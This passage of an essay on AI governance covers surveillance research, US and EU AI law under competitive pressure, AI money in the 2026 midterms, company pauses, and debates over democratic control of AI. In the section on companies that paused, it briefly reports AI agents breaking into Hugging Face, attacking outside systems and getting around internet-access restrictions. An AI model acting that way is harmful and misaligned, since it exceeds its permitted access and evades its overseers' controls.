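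The weather comparison is clever but not conclusive. Local governments that bought cameras may also have hired informers or arrested organisers, and the economists could not fully separate these effects, although they checked other explanations such as local wealth. A count based on news reports will also miss protests that censors suppress. If officials who bought more cameras also censored more, the cameras would look more effective than they were. The study also predates today's AI agents, which can search and interpret recordings that police officers once had to watch.

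Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) suggests that surveillance can affect people who never protest. Xu studied an earlier digital surveillance programme in Chinese counties. As the programme expanded, local governments spent more on security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. This fits Drago and Laine's argument, since better surveillance gives rulers less to fear from their people.

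Both studies concern a country that was already a dictatorship, so they cannot show that the same tools would turn a democracy into one. Police in democracies use facial recognition too, but people there can challenge how they use it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. He sued, but the city did not settle until June 2024, when it agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on the basis of a facial-recognition match alone.

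## American and European AI law under pressure from the race

In 2025 and 2026, several American states adopted laws on advanced AI, the Trump administration tried to override them, and the European Union (EU) postponed part of its AI Act. Politicians often said they were acting to keep up with foreign rivals. Competition was probably also a cause of some decisions for which they did not give that reason, but it does not explain all of them.

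| Measure | What happened | Part played by competition |
|---|---|---|
| Federal action against state laws | Trump ordered it in December 2025 | Stated reason |
| Colorado's AI Act | The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 | Likely cause, partly through federal pressure |
| New York's RAISE Act | The governor signed a weaker version in December 2025 | Likely cause of the weaker terms |
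| Illinois SB 315 | The governor signed it in July 2026 | Neither |
| EU high-risk duties | The EU postponed them by 12 to 16 months | Stated reason, along with unfinished standards |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed it in September 2026 | Likely reason it is voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Trump announced it in October 2026 | Stated reason |

### Washington against the states

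Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 it came close to banning state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Later that month the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Chiang quotes its opening, which calls American dominance in technology a "national security imperative". The plan also proposed considering a state's AI rules when deciding on federal funding, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws.

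Trump took up that idea on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, where he argued that American companies could win the race only if they were free from cumbersome regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

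Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has objected at every stage that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a different theory, that existing federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to decide this. By late November no court had settled either argument.

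Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on it. The Act was meant to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires telling people when AI is in use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure was probably only one cause of the change, since Polis already had doubts about the original Act when he signed it and local businesses had opposed it from the start.

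Congress returned to the subject in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It would bar new state requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but states could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

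On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed turning this limit into a minimum standard, so that states could keep any law that protected people better than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

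The governors' bipartisan national association has taken a similar position to Trahan's. On 22 November it asked Congress to deal with national and international risks and leave states free to govern AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Repeat violators could have faced fines of up to $30 million.

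About a week after Trump's executive order, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act, but only once legislators had agreed to weaken it. The final law drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fine to $3 million. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Hochul said she wanted to match a California law from September 2025 and create a common standard while Congress did nothing. AI companies and investors had lobbied hard against the stronger version, arguing that it would hold back American innovation. Competition therefore probably helped weaken the Act, but New York still passed a law while the federal government was threatening to sue.

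Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires independent audits of leading AI developers from 2028. Few firms know how to audit the most advanced models, and both they and the developers will need time to prepare. Competition doesn't seem to explain the law or its timetable. But the original FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, would have stopped states from adding new duties in some areas, including audits.

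### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts some of its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, assessing asylum claims, assisting judges and trying to influence how people vote. Providers must test these systems, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July, delayed them until 2 December 2027. The EU also delayed the duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

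When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted simpler rules to make Europe more competitive. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July. Some delay might have been necessary even without this pressure, because the standards were late. But late standards alone do not explain why the Commission made the delay part of a wider effort to cut digital regulation.

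The postponement has little effect on the race to build superintelligence. It leaves in place separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. It affects democracy more immediately, because the high-risk list covers much of the work of police, border officials and courts. Governments can automate that work for another sixteen months before the new safeguards apply, though ordinary privacy and discrimination law still protects people.

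### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump compared the one-page document to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

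The same day, he ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The Accord therefore covers the models companies are building now, whether or not they far exceed human experts.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for fixing problems. The signatories also promise to keep their models from hacking into other systems.

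No government body appoints the auditors, and the Accord does not give them a common method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can choose an auditor it finds easy to work with, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish what the auditor finds, so the public and Congress may learn very little. Anthropic's Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord's text allows for future laws.

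The Accord's stated purpose was safety. Competition is the most likely reason it is voluntary, because Trump has repeatedly refused to slow an industry he considers essential to American dominance. He may also have political reasons to avoid regulating the industry, since AI investors have donated heavily to Republicans.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that the force's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead of the rest of the world (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

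The Force has also taken on some oversight. Its members met the companies on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines they set. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and their board committees will aim to meet by the end of January 2027. The same officials are now responsible for helping the industry win the race and for overseeing its conduct. Critics of Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected to a similar mix of promotion and oversight.

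### How far AI may advance before a law takes effect

Illinois will begin its audits about eighteen months after Pritzker signed the law. Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it would double 4.5 times before the audits begin:

2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If an AI system can now do a task that takes an expert one working day, its successor would be able to do a task that takes about a month. If the length of the tasks doubled only every seven months, as it did over the longer period since 2019, it would increase about sixfold, and the successor could do a task that takes slightly more than a working week.

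Longer delays matter much more. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over three years, the faster rate would produce a 512-fold increase (nine doublings), and the slower rate about a 35-fold increase. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

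These figures measure capability on certain tasks, mainly in software. They do not show that courts or legislatures would be 23 times weaker, or that society would suffer 23 times as much harm. The harm depends on who has the system, what they do with it, and whether anyone can stop or reverse it. A careless government can do more damage with a crude program than people do when they use a far better one to write software.

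A law can also start late and still keep up with the technology. Illinois's auditors will examine the models that exist in 2028, so the law doesn't have to predict what those models can do. But an incident before then could do lasting damage that an audit could later explain but not undo. The FRONTIER Act could fall behind the technology more easily because it covers only models trained with at least a fixed amount of computing. If better algorithms allowed developers to build equally capable models with less, those models could fall outside the law.

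The Accord is much faster, giving companies only three months from its signing to hire auditors. The companies could agree to it quickly because nobody can enforce it. The New York and Illinois laws took longer because each needed votes in two chambers and a governor's signature, but a company that ignores them will have to answer to officials it did not choose.

### Money in the midterm elections

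AI companies' executives and investors also tried to choose the people who would write these laws. Americans can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political groups that may support or attack candidates but not coordinate with them. Two networks of these groups focused on AI. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but Public First reported its own total.

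| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's Dario Amodei |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| New York's 12th district primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

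Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed Federal Election Commission records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's contest. That is slightly less than the total in the table. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan and lost to Micah Lasher in June.

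Leading the Future may have helped to defeat Bores, but nobody can say how much. The network supporting him spent almost twice as much as the one opposing him, and Lasher was a former aide to the retiring congressman. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The spending also alarmed some of its funders, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested.

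Official records do not always show where the money came from. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a campaign finance watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The networks spent little on the general election, and by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to close contests. But groups connected with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats her defeat as part of a wider rejection of Silicon Valley's donors, though Democrats were winning across the country for other reasons too.

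The number of winning candidates is a poor measure of the networks' influence. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI laws that its funders opposed. The money may matter more after an election, when a grateful legislator can help block a bill or a nervous one can decide not to propose it.

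### What the new Congress can do

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by early December 2026. Its main AI legislation of the previous two years, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent, including fake ones. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled in September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

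The Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in November, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Earlier polls had suggested that few people ranked AI among the most important issues (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The exit poll may therefore partly reflect concern about electricity bills and construction rather than superintelligence.

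The new majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. Opponents need to block a bill at only one of these stages, which gives the industry an advantage even when most voters want stricter rules.

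Lawmakers agree more on chip exports. House leaders of both parties support using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China, although Congress had not finished the bill by the start of December. Fear of China makes such rules easier to pass because they restrain a rival as well as American companies.

Congress could start investigations sooner than it could pass a new law. A committee needs only its own majority to summon witnesses, and Democrats have promised to question AI companies about safety incidents. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, expects them to also ask how the Pentagon uses AI and what limits it accepts. That could bring the issues in Anthropic's contract dispute before Congress. Legislators would gain information they now lack, but they would still depend on outside experts to judge the companies' answers. AP's *Beyond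 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that judging them is becoming harder as models do more work on their own.

### Companies that paused

In 2026, some AI companies stopped work that their rivals were continuing, so competition left them at least some choice.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise and would no longer commit to pausing alone unless it had a significant lead. The company argued that stopping while others carried on could leave the most advanced AI to less careful developers. Reasoning of this kind makes a race dangerous, because every developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can use it.

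That summer both leading American companies paused some work anyway. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and reportedly shelved a model release planned for October.

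These pauses show that a company can stop briefly without giving up the race. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a two-week pause sets a developer back by about 8 per cent on this measure, which is small when its rivals are a few months behind. If a fast take-off made research ten times faster, the same pause would lose the developer twenty weeks of progress at the present pace, enough for task length to more than double.

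The companies also paused mainly after something had gone wrong. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. Competition may have made those warnings easier to ignore, though managers dismiss warnings for many other reasons. Once the attacks were public, a pause also helped to reassure customers and regulators, so it partly served the companies' own interests.

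On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg indicated that he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down, although he had delayed one of Meta's models over safety concerns.

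Evaluators were the easiest part to accept because they do not force a company to fall behind. Agreeing to slow down would require the leading companies to give up more, and they could not safely slow down if Meta or a Chinese developer kept going. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could also break antitrust law unless the government allowed it. Executives who support a slower pace may therefore sincerely want regulation that binds everyone, but continue to race until they get it.

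Money adds to the pressure. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay listing its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. The day he said this, OpenAI also launched products designed to let AI act more independently.

### Would lighter rules keep democracies ahead?

Supporters of light regulation share Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese dominance. They argue that a rule that gives China the lead in AI could harm free institutions far more than the abuse it was meant to prevent. In their view, democracies could still pass stricter laws later but might never regain the lead.

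Their strongest practical argument is against having fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do so. Such conflicts hurt small companies most because they cannot afford a large legal department. Rules that drive out small companies could also leave fewer companies in control of AI, which would weaken one of the checks that competition provides.

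CCIA's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that would come from taxes on the extra growth he expects from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and much of it concerns businesses that use AI rather than the few frontier developers.

Colorado's original Act affected many ordinary businesses, so complaints about its cost deserved serious attention. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act cover only the largest developers, which already test their models and can afford the reporting. Neither requires a company to wait for official permission before releasing a model, which would be the most direct way to slow it down. Security requirements could even help preserve a lead by making models harder to steal.

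The US government's chip policy suggests that staying ahead of China is not its only concern. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. Supporters say such sales keep China dependent on American technology and give American companies more money for research. Even so, selling hundreds of thousands of chips could reduce America's lead over China more than a duty to report safety incidents would.

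Light regulation could also slow the AI industry by losing public support. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. A country cannot stay ahead in AI without places to build data centres, and people might be more willing to have one nearby if they trusted the government to control AI.

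## Whether calls for democratic AI get in the way of analysis

In recent fights over AI law, supporters of lighter rules and supporters of stricter ones both claimed to be defending democracy. Some writers on AI complain that people can invoke democracy without answering the hard question of who would settle disagreements and how. Others reply that experts who dismiss democracy as a slogan end up leaving the largest decisions to themselves or to AI companies.

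### A question at the Singularity Summit

In September 2007, at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about AI that might surpass people, the futurist Jamais Cascio called for democratic, multinational development of such AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on its dangers, asked him to compare two hypothetical projects. In one, a group of democratic republics builds AI together, and the usual politicking gives some interest groups far more than others. In the other, rebel programmers build an AI in a basement and tell it to poll everyone on Earth, dropping phones to those without one, and do whatever the majority says. Yudkowsky asked which project was more democratic and whether Cascio would feel safe with either.

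As Yudkowsky tells it in *Applause Lights*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Cascio dismissed both examples and suggested something like the Human Genome Project. When Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a structure like that, Cascio said he did not know.

Cascio later objected that the story left out important parts of his answers. He had also said that the consortium's messy process would have real benefits, and that settling such conflicts was an important unsolved problem. Yudkowsky acknowledged misremembering some details. The story is therefore a little unfair to Cascio, but his proposal did lack the part Yudkowsky asked about.

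Yudkowsky concludes that "the substance of a democracy is the specific mechanism that resolves policy conflicts". If everyone wanted the same policy, nobody would need democracy. The mechanism could be a referendum, a legislature or even an AI that responds to voters, but there has to be one. He compares a speaker who calls for a democratic solution without having any mechanism in mind to the sign that tells a studio audience when to clap. He also recalls a dictator who claimed that his country was already democratic and merely lacked a few factors, such as the expression of the people's will. (This was General Roberto Viola of Argentina, talking to Time magazine in 1981.)

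Yudkowsky's definition is too broad, because a king or a lottery can also resolve conflicts over policy. A mechanism is democratic if the people it governs have a roughly equal say and can use it again to reverse a decision or remove whoever made it. The AI in the basement polls everyone, but nobody outside the basement can stop the programmers from changing its instructions.

### Reversing the sentence

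Yudkowsky suggests detecting an applause light by reversing the sentence. The reverse of "we need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" is "we should not balance the risks and opportunities of AI". Since hardly anyone would say that, the original sentence probably tells the audience nothing new. He accepts that such a sentence can introduce a topic, stress the importance of a specific proposal or criticise an unbalanced one, and is suspicious only when no specifics follow.

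The result of reversing a sentence depends on what people currently disagree about. Some now think nobody should build superintelligence, whatever the opportunities, so the reversed sentence states a position that people hold. Vague sentences can also be useful, depending on what accompanies them. In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Nobody wanted AI to be fragile and harmful, but the letter came with a list of research questions, and the signatures showed younger researchers that respected colleagues took the subject seriously.

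The claim "AI should be democratic" fails the test because almost nobody asks for undemocratic AI. A more specific claim, such as "A randomly chosen assembly should decide whether our police may use facial recognition", passes because many police chiefs and elected councillors would object to it. The test is useful for finding claims that need more detail, but it cannot show that the idea behind them is wrong.

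### Ways to stop and ways to decide

Some recent appeals to democracy are more specific than Cascio's. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. Officials would have leverage because they can refuse the permits and grid connections that data centres need.

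This is a mechanism for stopping that a county board could use next week, but it is less useful for deciding what should happen afterwards. Somebody would have to write the standards, judge whether a company had met them, and choose between a town that wanted the jobs and a neighbouring town that feared for its water supply.

A lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in a San Francisco court in November 2026 has the same limitation. It asks the court to stop leading AI companies from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI Systems* reports that the head of one group wants a freeze until Americans "have a say and a stake" in the technology's future. A judge could order the freeze if the law supported it, but could not design a way for Americans to have that say.

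Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been challenged on this point too. In late November, he wrote that AI must be governed by "legitimate democratic processes", in response to a report that some people at Anthropic wanted superintelligent systems to take over certain decisions. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* asks which processes he means. He had told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, since a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. This rules out sole control by Washington, so his call for democratic processes has some content. But he thought joint governance would take years to arrange, and he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, joint governance may come too late for the decisions it was meant to cover.

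Obsolete also objects to the questions companies ask the public. Anthropic and a nonprofit consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles Claude should follow, but Anthropic decided what to do with the answers, and nobody asked the participants whether the company should be building such systems at all. People have little power when they vote on options that someone else chose. Obsolete is less convincing when it predicts that no public would agree to build AI that replaces human labour. Even voters who expect AI to do more harm than good might vote to build it if they thought China would otherwise build it first.

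### Four meanings of democratising AI

Even people with definite plans may have different aims. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims that AI companies describe with the same phrase.

| What more people get | Example | A problem it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | A free chatbot | Some people use it to do harm |
| A part in developing it | A model that anyone may download and modify | Nobody can enforce limits on it afterwards |
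| A share of the profits | A company's promise to give away very large profits | The company still makes all the decisions |
| Influence over its governance | A citizens' assembly that rules on what companies may release | The public may choose to restrict the other three |

Democratizing AI can mean giving the public more say over how it is governed or letting more people use it, and these aims can conflict. An AI tool that discovers drugs can also find new poisons, and few people outside the pharmaceutical industry would benefit from running it themselves. Voters might sensibly let only licensed researchers use the tool and ask that everyone have access to the medicines.

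Cascio may have been thinking about how AI is developed. According to *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued at the summit that work on greater-than-human AI should be open source. Open development would let many people inspect and improve a system without any vote. But Yudkowsky was asking about governance, which openness doesn't settle, because the contributors could still disagree about whether to switch the system on.

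Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended its release of an image-generating model by warning against letting a centralised, unelected body control powerful technology. But Stability AI was itself unelected, and once people have downloaded a model, no later vote can recall it.

Seger and colleagues prioritize governance because they think the other aims are worth pursuing only if the people affected want them. They suggest companies say "broad accessibility" when that is all they mean. They also say the purpose of democratic governance is legitimacy rather than agreement, meaning people who dislike a decision can still accept that the process was fair and well considered.

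Deciding who counts as affected is harder. A superintelligence built in California could change the lives of people in Lagos, yet a national referendum in the United States would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's population. A vote alone cannot settle this question, because someone must first decide who may vote.

### What a majority should not decide

The blogger Andy Masley worries about democratic mechanisms that work too well. His *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* contrasts two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops any of them from forcing one way of life on the rest. Homogenising democracy assumes that good ordinary people share the right values, and that a democratic society should therefore organise itself around those values and override everyone else.

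He imagines a town where 80 per cent of people are Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If every new building needs the voters' approval, the Muslims may never get a mosque. The town has a clear way to resolve the conflict, so it would satisfy Yudkowsky's demand, but a liberal democracy would not put that decision to a vote.

Masley thinks some opponents of AI make the same mistake when they say nobody is asking for data centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, and he wants their wishes to count too. He also doubts that people who want AI models to reflect the public's values would like the result. In a poll he cites, more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably.

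Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes how Google set up an external ethics board that included the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Campaigners objected to her views on gender and sexuality, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. Many people who want wider participation in AI would object to some of the people it would include.

The comparison with a mosque is weaker for data centres, because constitutions protect worship, while towns routinely refuse permission for factories over noise, traffic or water use. Masley believes that data centres impose no more on their neighbours than other industries do and that many stories about them are false. He may be right, but a planning hearing is a reasonable place to check those claims.

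Pluralism lets a town have both a church and a mosque, but it has less to offer when everyone must live with the same outcome. If governments let each company decide whether to build superintelligence, the first to succeed will have decided for everyone. Masley largely accepts this, and supports public control over AI that concentrates power or creates extreme dangers, just as he thinks people should have a say in whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons.

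### Is democracy the goal?

Michael Dickens, who expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default, doubts that we should try to preserve democracy for its own sake. He much prefers it to totalitarianism, but says we really want "a truly good form of government", which nobody has yet discovered. If we used superintelligence to make liberal democracy permanent, we might never get anything better.

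This is a useful warning about lock-in. Many democratic institutions suit the conditions of the time when they were designed. The US Constitution originally left four months between a presidential election and the inauguration, partly because news and politicians travelled by horse. A country that had made every detail permanent in 1789 would have regretted it. AI may also raise problems that today's constitutions do not address, such as whether digital minds should vote.

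Some features of democracy do not depend on old technology, however. People disagree about what good government is, and rulers make mistakes and abuse their power. A society that wants to discover a better system needs freedom to criticise the existing one and a peaceful way to replace it. Locking in those features would rule out far fewer improvements than locking in a particular voting system. Germany's constitution makes a similar distinction. Parliament can amend most of it but cannot abolish the democratic principle or the protection of human dignity.

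Dickens's alternative also fails Yudkowsky's test, because nobody wants a bad form of government, and people who want a good one may agree on nothing else. If a superintelligence proposed a replacement for democracy, somebody would have to decide whether it was an improvement. Unless Dickens is willing to leave that decision to whoever controls the system, he needs a way to resolve disagreements about it, and that method would probably look quite democratic.

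Philosophers disagree about whether democracy has value beyond its results. If it doesn't, we should replace it as soon as we find something that governs better. But some think that giving people an equal say is part of treating them as equals, so even an excellent ruler would wrong people by denying them that say. Anyone who starts by assuming that democracy is only a means has already taken a side in this debate.

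### Which people in a democracy would win?

Aschenbrenner and others argue that democracies must win the race to superintelligence. They compare countries, which leaves out Katzke and Futerman's worry that only a few people inside the winning country would control the system.

One way to show the problem is to replace the country's name with an office. "The United States must have superintelligence before China" sounds to many Americans like a defence of freedom. Fewer would support "The president must have superintelligence before China, and may use it without asking Congress", especially if they imagined a president they had voted against. Supporters of the race can answer this by saying who would share control. Until they do, calling a country a democracy describes how it chose its leaders in the past, but gives no assurance that it could still remove them once they had superintelligence.

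In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI developers of professing respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris as saying that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion. Harris also says that leaders of AI laboratories privately believe there is a 20 per cent chance of everyone dying and are willing to take that bet.

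Harris's account of what these leaders believe is second-hand. Societies do not normally hold a referendum on a new technology, and they did not hold one on the internet. But governments do require a company to get permission before it builds a nuclear power station, because an accident could kill people who had no part in the decision. If developers think their product might kill everyone, they have a weak case for needing less permission than a power company.

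### Legitimacy as a requirement

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that someone can state a requirement before knowing how to meet it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without consent, even if the operation would benefit the patient. The rule is no help in performing the surgery, and for a long time hospitals had no good procedures for obtaining consent. But it still forbade operations that doctors thought were best for their patients.

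Democratic legitimacy can restrict plans for AI in the same way. Suppose an analyst compares a single secret project under a trusted director with a slower one that Congress and the courts can inspect. The secret project scores better on speed and protection from spies. But it fails if the analyst also requires that people outside the project be able to dismiss its director, even after the superintelligence is working. The analyst can apply that requirement without a complete theory of democracy.

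Yudkowsky's question is still fair, because a requirement that no available plan could meet would give no guidance. Just as hospitals eventually had to decide who could consent for an unconscious patient, people who demand that the public consent to superintelligence have to say what would count as consent, and what should happen if one country's voters agree and another's refuse.

### Who benefits from leaving it to experts?

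In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues the reverse, that talk of superintelligence keeps people from thinking about institutions. He says executives who warn of extinction make themselves seem indispensable, and the urgency makes public deliberation look like a luxury. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect warehouse workers whom software already monitors and neighbourhoods that police already watch.

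He uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 to show who held power. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had a clear mechanism for restraining Altman, but the mechanism failed because the people with the money and the skills supported him.

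Pointing out who gains from a warning does not refute it, because a warning can be both profitable and true, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Warnings from inside the industry have also helped its opponents, as when the groups that sued in San Francisco quoted AI executives in their complaint. O'Sullivan also overstates how far rules for future systems have displaced other concerns. One of his main examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked eleven months before the essay appeared.

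His argument is stronger as advice about whom to trust. Experts on superintelligence often work for the companies building it, receive money from the same donors or hope for jobs in the same few places. They may honestly conclude that people like themselves should make the decisions. A public that hears only from them cannot easily tell good judgement from self-interest. The remedy is to give people with different interests enough power and information to check the experts' claims.

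O'Sullivan does suggest some mechanisms, including giving citizens' assemblies real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition, letting workers take part in decisions about the software used to manage them, and making developers demonstrate safety before release. He notes that people can judge whether predictive policing should exist without understanding the mathematics used to train it. This argument works well for policing, where the dispute is mostly about values. But whether to build superintelligence also depends on how likely its makers are to lose control of it, and voters would need expert help to judge that.

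### Can the public correct the experts?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that the many can be wiser than the few, mainly because a large, varied group can look at a problem in more ways than a small group of very able people who think alike. One person can notice what the others missed when the group deliberates, as a doubtful juror does in the film *Twelve Angry Men*, and people's errors can cancel out when they vote.

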